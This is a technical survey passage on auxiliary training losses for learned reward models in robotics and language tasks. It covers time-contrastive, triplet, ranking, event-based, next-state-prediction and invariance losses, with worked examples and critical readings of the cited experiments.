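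The method also uses the similarity scores while the agent is acting, which is unusual for an auxiliary loss. When an instruction has several parts, such as "go to the red box, then go to the blue key", the method compares each part with the episode so far. If the similarity for one part jumps to at least twice its earlier average, the method treats that part as finished and hides it from the policy. This improved results further, most clearly on tasks with many steps. A jump can also mean that the red box has just come into view, so the method rarely hides parts early in training, when the scores are least reliable.

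Restricting the loss to successes keeps wrong targets out, but it also excludes failed attempts from the matching loss. Its mismatched pairs, and the 2022 team's swapped examples, mostly show somebody doing a different task competently, whereas an agent in training does the right task badly. That may be part of why the 2020 evaluation model did so much worse on the best agent's episodes than on human ones, although the group did not test this explanation. To learn the difference between carrying the robot to the bed and leaving it there, the encoder has to represent how a scene changes over time, and comparing one video with two instructions does little to train it to do so.

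## Learning from the order of events

The timestamps in a recording of a successful attempt roughly track progress. If someone asks an agent to put the white robot on the bed and the agent succeeds, a late frame of the video usually shows a scene closer to the request than an early frame does. Developers can train a reward model on this order without paying annotators. A hundred frames contain 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later frame, but the pairs overlap so much that they hold far less information than 4,950 independent pairs would. Both frames in a pair usually show the same room and objects, so recognising the objects is not enough to put the frames in order.

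### The losses

Roy and colleagues wrote the best-known losses of this kind in a common notation. Let $v_t$ be the encoder's vector for frame $t$, $w$ its vector for the instruction, and $S$ a similarity between two vectors, such as the cosine.

The time-contrastive loss (TCN) uses three frames of one video, with $i<j<k$, and a frame $v'$ from another video. For a batch of $B$ videos it is

$$L_{\text{TCN}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln\frac{e^{S(v_i,v_j)}}{e^{S(v_i,v_j)}+e^{S(v_i,v_k)}+e^{S(v_i,v')}}$$

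Training makes frame $i$ more similar to the nearby frame $j$ than to the distant frame $k$ or to the other video. There is no goal in this formula. Neighbouring frames are still neighbours when a video runs backwards, so the encoder learns which scenes lie close together in time but not which direction leads to success. A text version supplies the direction by comparing frames with the instruction:

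$$L_{\text{TCN-text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln\frac{e^{S(v_j,w)}}{e^{S(v_j,w)}+e^{S(v_i,w)}+e^{S(v',w)}}$$

Now the later frame has to be more similar to the instruction than the earlier one. The frame from the other video works like a mismatched pair in the matching loss, and it can be a false negative for the same reason.

Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) treats similarity to a goal frame as an estimate of how close the task is to completion. One part of the loss raises the similarity between an early frame and a goal frame from later in the video. The other part grows when a frame is more similar to the goal than the next frame is. The text version replaces the goal frame with the instruction.

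R3M sums the image and text versions of the time-contrastive loss. LIV sums the image and text versions of VIP and a third loss that matches images with instructions across the batch. Roy and colleagues simplified both methods by leaving out their regularisation terms. They also dropped R3M's small network, which takes the first frame of the video as an additional input.

The triplet loss is the simplest. It uses the instruction, an earlier frame $i$ and a later frame $j$:

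$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; S(v_i,w) - S(v_j,w) + \alpha\big)$$

The margin $\alpha$, which Roy and colleagues set to 0.3, is how much higher the later frame's similarity to the instruction must be than the earlier frame's for the loss to be zero. Suppose the instruction is "open the green drawer", and the similarity is 0.50 for the earlier frame and 0.62 for the later one. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.12, so the loss is $0.50 - 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.18$. A training step raises the later frame's score and lowers the earlier frame's. If the scores reach 0.70 and 0.35, the gap exceeds the margin and the loss is zero. If the two original scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.42.

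This loss is close to the Bradley-Terry loss, with timestamps replacing the annotator's preferences. The Bradley-Terry gradient shrinks gradually, but the triplet gradient (with respect to the two similarities) stays constant until the gap reaches the margin and then becomes zero. In a long video, some pairs will always fall short of the margin. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so at most seven frames can have similarities that are all at least 0.3 apart.

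### When the similarity is the reward

A time loss is auxiliary when a separate head produces the reward. The time loss in Roy and colleagues' study was not auxiliary, because they used the similarity $S(v_t,w)$ itself as the reward.

Rewards of this kind do not need a time loss or any further training. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) used CLIP unmodified. They rewarded a simulated humanoid with the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of its current image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for five of the eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It was 64% for hands on hips, and zero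 for standing on one leg and for crossing the arms.

They also tried to remove irrelevant parts of the image vector with the help of a neutral description, "a humanoid robot". Let $g$ be the goal's text vector, $b$ the neutral one and $s$ the image vector, all of length 1, and let $\text{proj}\,s$ be the point nearest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}\,s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2$$

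Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, not the triplet margin. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$ only the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

These rewards depend heavily on the vision-language model and on how natural the images look. The agent could learn four of the poses only with rewards from the largest public CLIP model. In one comparison, the success rate rose from 36% with the simulator's original appearance to 91% with different textures, and to 100% with a different camera angle as well.

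Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, made the reward depend on how the goal compares with other goals. They divided each similarity by a temperature $\tau$ and turned the results into probabilities:

$$p = \frac{e^{S(v_t,w)/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} e^{S(v_t,w')/\tau}}$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With similarities of 0.30 for the goal and 0.25 for each of two alternatives, and $\tau = 0.02$, $p$ is 0.86. In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, agents trained on this reward also earned more of the true reward. Baumli and colleagues saw no over-optimisation within their training budget.

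Both methods suit goals that a single picture can show, such as a pose or an open app. Partial progress through a task is harder to judge. Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained model in Roy and colleagues' study picked the better of two moments 46.85% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When an expert robot pressed a button, the similarity between the image and "press the button" tended to fall during the attempt, which is the kind of error a time loss is meant to correct.

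### Stacking the losses

The pretrained model in Roy and colleagues' comparison was SigLIP2. The 132 expert demonstrations came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They covered 44 tasks, with three demonstrations per task, each recorded from three camera views.

The three unseen test tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. For the accuracy test described earlier, Roy and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and mediocre attempts. They also measured how steadily the score rose during 50 expert attempts per task, using a correlation scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

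| Loss | Better moment picked | Correlation with expert progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (SigLIP2 as pretrained) | 46.85% | −18.5 |
| Time-contrastive, text only | 65.93% | 60.4 |
| R3M: adds the image version | 66.40% | 61.4 |
| VIP, text only | 58.12% | 32.4 |
| VIP, text and image | 56.10% | 28.5 |
| LIV: also adds image-text matching | 52.07% | 34.0 |
| Triplet | 68.88% | 62.6 |

The table contains three tests of adding a loss to an existing one. Two are the steps from text-only VIP to LIV, each of which lowered accuracy. The third added the image version of the time-contrastive loss and raised accuracy by 0.47 points, which is too little to count as an improvement without error bars. One likely reason is that the test measures direction, which the image version does not contain. The triplet loss has only one term, yet it came first on both measures.

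LIV's low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Training with LIV was unstable, so Roy and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the other losses. Every model trained for five passes over the data, so the LIV model may have changed less from the pretrained SigLIP2. Its accuracy lies between SigLIP2's and that of the two VIP versions, as one would expect if it had changed less. Its correlation with expert progress was slightly better than that of the VIP versions, so the matching loss did not worsen every measure.

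No loss produced a usable measure of progress for opening the door. Averaged over the three camera views, the correlations ranged from −31 for text-only VIP to 14 for R3M, and the triplet loss scored 7. The triplet model still picked the better of two moments 65% of the time. It could distinguish good states from bad ones in clumsy attempts but could not track progress through a competent one. Opening a door takes two stages, reaching the handle and then pulling, and Roy and colleagues suggest that such tasks need a different kind of method.

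The small data set also limits the conclusion. R3M and LIV are meant for pretraining on large collections of human video, which give the image terms much more data. With 132 attempts and a strong pretrained model, a simple loss has an advantage. The study gives good reason not to assume that each additional term helps, but it is weak evidence that the triplet loss is best in general.

### A ranking loss on whole videos

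All of these losses score single frames, which is a problem when the history matters. For example, a picture of a spoon in a pot does not show whether the robot has stirred once or three times. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean et al., 2024) therefore scores the whole video up to each moment. It encodes the frames and the instruction with CLIP, then passes the ordered frame vectors and the text vector to a Transformer, which outputs a score $S(v_{1:t},w)$ for the first $t$ frames.

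The training loss has a contrastive part, which compares every video in the batch with every instruction, and a ranking part:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; S(v_{1:t},w) - S(v_{1:t+1},w)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of videos in the batch, and the scores inside the sum belong to video $n$. The ranking part penalises only drops in score. If the scores over a successful video are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, only the fall from 0.4 to 0.3 adds to the loss, contributing 0.1 before weighting. The ranking part amounts to a triplet loss on consecutive moments with a margin of zero. A constant score would also have a ranking loss of zero, so the contrastive part must push the scores of successful videos above the rest.

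The ablation used 19 test scenes. In each, a robot arm started from the same position and grasped different objects, and the model had to score the correct grasp above all the others.

| Ranking weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 3.3 | 82.1% |
| 10 | 83.2% |
| 33 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 85.3% |

Every weight above zero gave higher accuracy than training without the ranking loss, which is encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The difference between 80.0% and 88.4% is 1.6 scenes out of 19, and Alakuijala and colleagues chose the weight of 33 on the same 19 scenes, so the best figure overstates the method's accuracy. Randomly altering the training images had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 52.6% to 72.6% in the same architecture before they added the ranking loss.

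They then trained policies on six Meta-World tasks that the reward model had not encountered. Policies that received the learned score plus a large bonus for completing the task succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 41% for policies that received only the bonus. With R3M's reward in place of theirs, success was 16%, which is worse than using no learned reward. Because these comparisons change the architecture, the pretraining and the loss all at once, they show that the complete system is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from ranking.

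### The same idea in text

In a written answer, the words take the place of video frames. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss to a text reward model that is otherwise trained on comparisons in the usual way. The contrastive loss is auxiliary here because a separate head outputs the reward.

For each comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer, the method works as follows.

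1. Pick two positions in the preferred answer, $i$ and a later one $j$. Their vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ form the positive pair.
2. Pick any position $m$ in the preferred answer and any position $n$ in the rejected one. Their vectors form the negative pair.
3. Raise the cosine similarity of the positive pair and lower that of the negative pair.

$$L_C = -\ln\sigma\big(\cos(h_i,h_j)\big) - \ln\Big(1-\sigma\big(\cos(h_m,h_n)\big)\Big), \qquad L = L_R + 0.5\,L_C$$

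If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.2, the contrastive loss is $0.438 + 0.798 = 1.236$. If the similarities are 0.9 and −0.3, the loss falls to 0.896. This loss is meant to make the vector halfway through an answer indicate whether the answer is likely to turn out well.

Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 257,584 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

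| Benchmark | Comparisons only | With the contrastive loss | With goals from arbitrary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The training problems came from GSM8k and MATH, so the other five benchmarks test generalisation. The loss improved results on all seven, by 0.09 on MATH and by 0.01 on GSM-Hard. On Helpful-Harmless, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5%. Of these methods, this one gives the clearest evidence that a contrastive auxiliary loss can make a separate reward head more accurate.

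The work of Nath and colleagues is weaker evidence for using time as a label. When they drew the vectors $h_j$ and $h_n$ from arbitrary answers, often to other problems, results fell below those of the ordinary reward model on five of the seven benchmarks (last column of the table). The gain therefore depends on the preference labels. Order contributes little, because cosine similarity is symmetric and the loss is the same whichever of the two positions came first. The loss mainly applies one judgement about a whole answer to every step of it.

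The separate head also offers only limited protection. Nath and colleagues compared the reward for unfinished answers with the similarity between those answers' vectors and the average vector of preferred answers. With a reward head of one linear layer, the correlation was at least 0.98, so the reward nearly duplicated the contrastive similarity. An unfinished answer could therefore score highly just because it looked promising. A head with several layers reduced the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92 but slightly lowered accuracy, for example from 0.708 to 0.693 on MATH.

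Policies trained on the improved reward solved an average of 1.7% more problems than policies trained on the ordinary one. Because of the high correlation, Nath and colleagues also trained for five times as long to check for over-optimisation. Accuracy did not collapse, which they attributed partly to the low learning rate usual in this kind of training.

### When later is not better

The main objection to using time as a label is that progress can stop or reverse. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops a cup while lifting it from a table to a shelf. The frame after the drop is later than the frame before it, but the task is further from completion.

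Such a mistake directly harms policy training. Many robot systems reward the policy with the change in estimated progress, roughly $p_{t+1} - p_t$. Suppose progress was 0.6 before the cup fell and should be 0.3 afterwards. A correct model gives a reward of −0.3. A model that has learned to increase its estimate over time might output 0.65, which gives the policy a reward of 0.05 for dropping the cup.

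Successful recordings contain a milder version of the problem, since operators often keep recording after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source and marked where the task ended, which took no more than two minutes per source. For most sources, the task ended 80% to 95% of the way through, and they labelled every later frame as complete.

Their results also show that a model trained only on time labels can follow successful attempts closely and still be almost useless for judging a policy that fails. On recordings from one Franka robot arm, such a model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with elapsed time in successful attempts. But its ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts scored 0.08, barely above chance. Adding the preference loss raised the ranking score to 0.54.

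One way to create examples of failure is to run part of a successful video backwards, so that a cup placed on a shelf, for example, returns to the table. Liang and colleagues gave the rewound frames falling progress labels and trained the model to prefer the original video. Removing these comparisons lowered the ranking score across all their unfamiliar scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing either of their other two sources of comparisons. The score fell to 0.56 without comparisons with videos of other tasks, and to 0.59 without real failures.

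Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that rewinding a video can produce physically impossible events. A dropped cup falls and rolls, but a rewound video shows the gripper carrying the cup back to where it came from. Nie and colleagues add that rewinding cannot show any state missing from the successful recordings, such as a cup on the floor.

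Another response is to train on real failures without assigning them progress values. Alakuijala and colleagues used failed videos only as mismatches in the contrastive part of their loss and kept them out of the ranking part. Liang and colleagues paired them with successful videos and labeled the failed video as the worse of each pair. In both cases the label covers the whole video, so it does not show when the attempt went wrong, and a failed attempt may have gone well for most of its length.

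To test whether this matters, Nie and colleagues took a reward model trained on time labels, continued its training in different ways, and used each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. With time labels alone, the policies' success rate averaged 19.6% over their training. Adding comparisons between whole videos gave 19.4%, while adding labels for specific events within a video, such as a drop or a recovery, gave 36.7%. Both additions used the same extra recordings. Showing the model those recordings with the event loss switched off gave 19.1%, so the gain came from the event labels.

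The event loss has the same shape as the triplet loss, but the order comes from what happened in the video instead of the timestamp. For a drop followed by a recovery, let $p_a$ be the predicted progress just before the drop, $p_r$ the prediction after the recovery, and $m$ a margin. Each frame $t$ in between contributes

$$\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

The loss can be computed without anyone specifying how much progress the drop destroyed. With $p_a = 0.60$, $p_r = 0.65$ and $m = 0.1$, a prediction of 0.62 after the drop gives a loss of 0.0144, and any prediction of 0.50 or less gives zero.

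Time labels were still necessary. A version that continued training with event labels alone got the direction of change right most often, in 59% of comparisons on held-out failures, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 over a typical video. Differences that small give the policy almost no reward. The version with both kinds of label, which produced the best policy results, got 54% right and used about half of the scale from 0 to 1. The version with time labels alone got 42% right.

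This result seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that comparisons between whole videos helped a great deal, including in a small test with policies, but the two groups measured different things. Liang and colleagues' ranking score depends on the final reward of each attempt, which a label for the whole video can correct. A policy rewarded at every step for the change in progress needs that change to have the right sign at the right moment. Nie and colleagues also designed the event labels they were testing and compared the methods on only four tasks, so their result does not show that comparing whole videos is unhelpful in general.

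Wang and colleagues built explicit progress values that fall during mistakes. They released 3,156 robot recordings, about 15.7 hours, in which annotators had marked the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong. Within a stage, the target progress value rises at a constant rate. During a mistake it falls at the same rate, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero, and then rises again through the rest of the stage. For example, if progress is 0.40 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame, a mistake lasting 50 frames lowers the target to 0.30. The rate of the fall is a convention, since dropping a bottle does not reduce progress gradually with each frame. Every recording ends in success, so the data include recoveries from mistakes but no failed attempts.

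Time was attractive as a label because it took no extra work to obtain, and these corrections remove much of that advantage. Nie and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, propose the events and had people annotate the same videos independently. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main category 87.6% of the time. Adapting a finished model to a new task takes much less work, about one minute of human time for five imperfect attempts.

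Some recent reward models use separate heads to predict failure. *FIERCE* (2026) trains a progress head alongside a network that predicts whether a proposed action will lead to failure, and both use the same features of the recent past. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) adds heads that predict the type of failure, its outcome and whether the robot is recovering. Because its vision encoder is frozen, these losses can change how the later layers use the image features but cannot teach the encoder to detect anything new.

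## Predicting what happens next and ignoring irrelevant changes

Losses based on the order of events assume that later moments are better than earlier ones, so they work best on recordings of success. Predicting the next frame doesn't require this assumption, so failed attempts, such as dropping a cup, are as usable as successful ones, and neither needs labels. An invariance loss trains the network to give equal rewards to two images that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall. Both losses are easy to apply because they don't use language, but for the same reason they provide no information about what an instruction asks for.

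### Predicting the next state

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) introduced REED, a method that adds next-state prediction to reward models for simulated robots. The reward model takes a state $s_t$ (measurements of the robot and its surroundings, or an image) and an action $a_t$, and outputs a reward for that single step. To compare two stretches of behaviour, the method adds up the rewards in each and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the totals. Without next-state prediction, nothing forces the model to represent what an action leads to, although people probably judge behaviour by its outcome.

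The prediction task supplies that pressure. For one recorded step, it works as follows.

1. One encoder turns the state into a vector and another does the same for the action. A further network combines the two into a single vector $z_t$, which is also the input to the reward head.
2. A linear layer predicts the next state's vector from $z_t$. It is deliberately simple, so that the knowledge of what happens next has to be in $z_t$.
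3. The state encoder processes the real next state, $s_{t+1}$, to produce the target.
4. Small projection layers shrink the prediction and the target to $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$, and the loss compares them.

The target is a vector, so the network does not have to reproduce every pixel of the next frame. But the network also produces this target, which risks representation collapse. The encoder could make every prediction perfect by turning every state into the same vector, which would make it useless. Metcalf and colleagues tested two versions of the loss, each with its own safeguard against collapse.

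The distillation version raises the cosine similarity between prediction and target:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\cos\big(\hat{y}_{t+1},\, \text{sg}(y_{t+1})\big)$$

Here sg stands for "stop gradient". Backpropagation treats the target as a constant, so a training step can move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a constant encoder would still reach the lowest possible loss, −1.

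The contrastive version trains the network to pick the real next state out of $K$ candidates. Slightly simplified, with a temperature $\tau$, it is

$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\ln\frac{e^{\cos(\hat{y}_{t+1},\,y_{t+1})/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\hat{y}_{t+1},\,y_k)/\tau}}$$

A constant encoder gives all $K$ candidates the same score, so its loss is $\ln K$, the same as for guessing, or about 5.5 with 256 candidates. An encoder can only get a lower loss by giving different states different representations.

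On the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, the recorded state measurements were very alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, and the distillation version often collapsed. The contrastive version was more robust. Metcalf and colleagues saw no collapse with images, whose average similarity was 0.7.

### Alternating with preference learning

REED alternates between training on the prediction loss and the reward loss instead of adding them together. On walking and running tasks, it pauses policy training every 20,000 or 30,000 steps to do this.

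1. Add the policy's latest experience to the stored data and train the encoder on next-state prediction.
2. Copy the encoder's weights into the reward model.
3. Find the pairs of segments on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and ask a teacher which segment in each pair is better.
4. Train the reward model on the preferences.
5. Recompute the rewards of all stored experience and resume policy training.

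With a budget of 50 labels, each round adds only five. The encoder, however, trains on every step the policy has taken.

The teacher was a program that preferred the segment with the higher true reward. The scores below are for the contrastive version with state measurements as input. A score is the policy's true reward divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training and over ten runs. "Without" means PEBBLE alone, an established preference-learning method to which Metcalf and colleagues added REED.

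| Labels | Two-legged walker, without | With | Four-legged walker, without | With | Running cheetah, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The gains are large with 50 or 100 labels, but with 1,000 they are small for two of the three robots. Metcalf and colleagues describe 50 labels with REED as equal to 500 without it, but in this table that is true only of the four-legged robot. The two-legged robot needs about 100 labels with REED to match the baseline with 500, and for the cheetah even 200 are not enough.

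REED saved more labels with images as input. For the two-legged walker, the baseline scored 0.11 with 1,000 labels, while REED scored 0.28 with 50 labels and 0.61 with 1,000. On the cheetah task, however, every version scored poorly from images, with none above 0.23.

Part of this improvement could come from training the policy and reward model together. To check, Metcalf and colleagues froze the trained reward models and used them to train policies from scratch. These policies did better with REED's rewards than with the baseline's, so REED had improved the rewards themselves.

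### Where prediction helped less

REED also changes the network, because it needs separate encoders for state and action. On the walking tasks, the new architecture made little difference without the prediction loss, so the improvement came from the loss. On the button-pressing task, however, the new architecture raised the score and adding the contrastive loss lowered it. With 2,500 labels, the original network scored 0.37, the new architecture alone 0.58, and the new architecture with the contrastive loss 0.49. With 20,000 labels, the scores were 0.72, 0.77 and 0.65.

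The benefit also depends on how the policy collects experience. When Metcalf and colleagues used REED with a different policy-learning algorithm, PPO, REED often made no difference and sometimes hurt performance. On the two-legged walker with 200 labels, adding REED lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.81. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the stored experience, which lets the encoder overfit the prediction task.

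Wrong labels are one of the main reasons to use an auxiliary loss. Metcalf and colleagues say that REED's benefits are especially pronounced when labels are wrong, but their figures do not support this well. With 50 correct labels, the contrastive loss raised the four-legged robot's score by 0.45. When the teacher got 10% of its answers wrong, the gain was 0.09. For the two-legged robot, the gain fell from 0.41 to 0.22.

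*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a policy will collect. The effect of predicting the next vector varied more across environments than the effects of the method's other components. The paper suggests that this extra loss helps a critic retain information when rewards are uninformative, but may hurt when rewards already provide enough information.

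Unlabelled experience can also improve a reward model without an auxiliary loss. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) had the reward model label pairs of segments itself and trained it on those labels when its confidence exceeded a threshold, usually 99%. They also cropped the segments in time, assuming that a slightly shorter or shifted clip would get the same preference. But if the cup falls in the last half-second and the crop removes it, the label no longer fits the clip. On a window-opening task, their policy matched one trained on the true reward with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests, SURF scored 0.47 on the two-legged walker with 50 labels, between the baseline and REED. On the robot-arm tasks, it scored about the same as contrastive REED.

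Prediction can even supply the reward. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train an encoder that is meant to leave out irrelevant visual variation. A second network learns how the encoder's vectors normally change during a task, and the policy receives reward when its behaviour comes to fit those predictions better. On 12 Meta-World tasks, policies trained with this reward plus the simulator's own reached a final success rate of 94.3%, compared with 65.2% for the best competing learned reward. However, the competing models were trained only on videos of the test tasks, while this one was trained mostly on large collections of robot video, so the difference in success rates cannot be attributed to prediction alone.

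### Equal rewards for equivalent images

Metcalf and colleagues also tried an invariance loss, to test whether any self-supervised task would work as well as prediction. It trained the state encoder to give similar vectors to an image and a slightly cropped or recoloured copy. This helped, but usually less than next-state prediction, which trains the encoder to learn what actions do. Averaged over all label budgets, the two-legged walker scored 0.09 with no extra loss, 0.20 with the invariance loss and 0.43 with the distillation version of next-state prediction. The four-legged robot scored 0.29, 0.50 and 0.64. On the cheetah task, the invariance loss came close to prediction, with 0.09 against 0.10.

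Koussios and colleagues designed their method, structure-aware fine-tuning (SAFT), around invariance. Their reward is the cosine similarity between the current image and a written goal. While the policy trains on this reward, SAFT updates a small set of added weights in the image encoder, about 0.2% of the model, and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

Its contrastive augmentation loss needs two sets of images for each observation $o$. The images $o^+$ show harmless changes that should leave the reward the same, and the images $o^-$ show different situations. With $r$ for the reward and std for the standard deviation, the loss is

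$$L_{\text{CAL}} = \beta\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^+_1),\dots,r(o^+_p)\big) - (1-\beta)\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^-_1),\dots,r(o^-_n)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model assigns 0.30 to an image, 0.26 to a mirror image of the same state, and 0.10 to an image of a different state. The standard deviation is 0.02 between the rewards for the image and its mirror image, and 0.10 between those for the image and the different state. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in all the main experiments, the loss is $0.5 \times 0.02 - 0.5 \times 0.10 = -0.04$. Raising the mirror image's reward to 0.30 would lower the loss to −0.05.

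The subtracted term prevents another form of collapse. At $\beta = 1$, a model that gave every image the same reward would score perfectly. When Koussios and colleagues varied $\beta$, policies did worse when either term had less weight.

However, the loss doesn't depend on which state has the higher reward. If the different state had a reward of 0.50 instead of 0.10, the loss would still be −0.04. It trains the model to separate the two states' rewards, but the information about which state is better has to come from the original vision-language model.

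Koussios and colleagues' other loss, for smoothness, takes a window of consecutive moments and scales the rewards and the states by their averages over the window. It then penalises the model unless, for every pair of moments, the difference in reward is about as large as the distance between the states. The loss rises when the reward jumps between similar states or stays flat across very different ones. Calculating it requires measurements such as positions and speeds, which an ordinary video does not contain. The assumption that similar states deserve similar rewards can also be wrong, since a gripper that has just let go of a cup is in nearly the same state as one still holding it.

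The experiments used one loss per environment and measured the result with EPIC distance, which is smaller the more closely two reward functions agree on what matters for optimal behaviour.

| Environment | Loss | Harmless change | Distance from true reward, before | After | Comparisons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole | Contrastive augmentation | Left-right flip | 0.4306 | 0.2782 | 5,608 |
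| MountainCar: drive out of a valley | Smoothness | None | 0.3106 | 0.2330 | 670 |
| Reach: move a robot arm to a target | Contrastive augmentation | Rotation by up to 40° | 0.3443 | 0.3129 | 13,516 |
| ReposeCube: turn a cube in a robot hand | Contrastive augmentation | Rotation by up to 30° | 0.2963 | 0.2605 | 8,755 |

The distance fell by 35% and 25% on the two toy problems but only 9% and 12% on the two robot tasks. Policies also learned faster. Averaging the rewards of an image and its altered copies, without training, did not work as well, so the benefit does not come only from smoothing out noise. On CartPole, where both losses apply, contrastive augmentation beat smoothness, and combining them brought no further gain. Training took about twice as long, for example 63 hours instead of 29 for the cube.

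The last column probably overstates the savings. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, and each one compared two consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. Reach had the most comparisons replaced but the smallest improvement in EPIC distance, which suggests that each comparison gave the model very little information. Metcalf and colleagues got much more out of their 50 comparisons, each between two 50-step segments chosen for disagreement, although on different tasks.

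### How much ground truth went in

Koussios and colleagues present SAFT as working without access to the true reward. The fine-tuning does work this way, but the starting models had already trained on the true reward for between 100 updates (MountainCar) and 4,320 (ReposeCube). The researchers did this to study a model that works imperfectly, as a better future model might without that training. Still, the table above shows how much SAFT improves a reward that is already partly right.

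Two additional experiments are closer to real use. On CartPole, an unmodified vision-language model could train a successful policy only with SAFT. SAFT also improved a model initially trained on preferences instead of true reward values, though the improvement was smaller than in the main experiments. The earlier results with weaker starting models showed that SAFT cannot fix a model that is unable to interpret the scene at all.

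Koussios and colleagues also used their knowledge of the true reward to choose the losses. A left-right flip doesn't change the reward in CartPole, because a pole leaning 15 degrees either way is equally far from upright. In MountainCar the true reward depends on how far right the car is, so no two positions are equivalent, and they used only the smoothness loss. The smoothness loss fails for Reach, where points on opposite sides of the target are far apart but deserve the same reward. They also adapted Reach to suit the method, with a camera centred above the arm and a reward that ignores height. Such choices take a person much less time than thousands of comparisons, but they are a form of supervision, and a mistake in them affects every image.

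### When the difference matters

Suppose the instruction is "put it on the left" and the image shows a cup to the left of a plate. Flipping the image moves the cup to the right, so the mirror image shows a failure. A developer who reuses the flip from CartPole without changing the instruction trains the model to reward both images equally.

Correct preference labels may not repair this. Take a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and add $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the two rewards. If annotators prefer the original to its mirror image, and $d$ is the original's reward minus the mirror image's, the loss on this pair is

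$$-\ln\sigma(d) + \frac{\lambda\,|d|}{2}$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model predicts a 75% probability that people prefer the original, even if every annotator prefers it. With $\lambda = 1$ or more, the two rewards are equal and the labels have no effect.

An invariance loss on the encoder's vectors can do more damage, because if an image and its mirror image have the same vector, no reward head can tell them apart, whatever the instruction. Metcalf and colleagues avoided this problem because none of their altered copies were flipped.

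One remedy is to change the text to match the flipped image, for example by replacing "left" with "right", so that both image-text pairs deserve the same reward. Alternatively, the developer can treat the mirror image as a different state, so that the loss pushes its reward away from the original's. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) combines both kinds of example for robot policies. The policy's actions should stay almost the same in an altered view that removes distracting objects and changes the background. Another view changes something about the target object, such as its position or orientation, and the actions should change.

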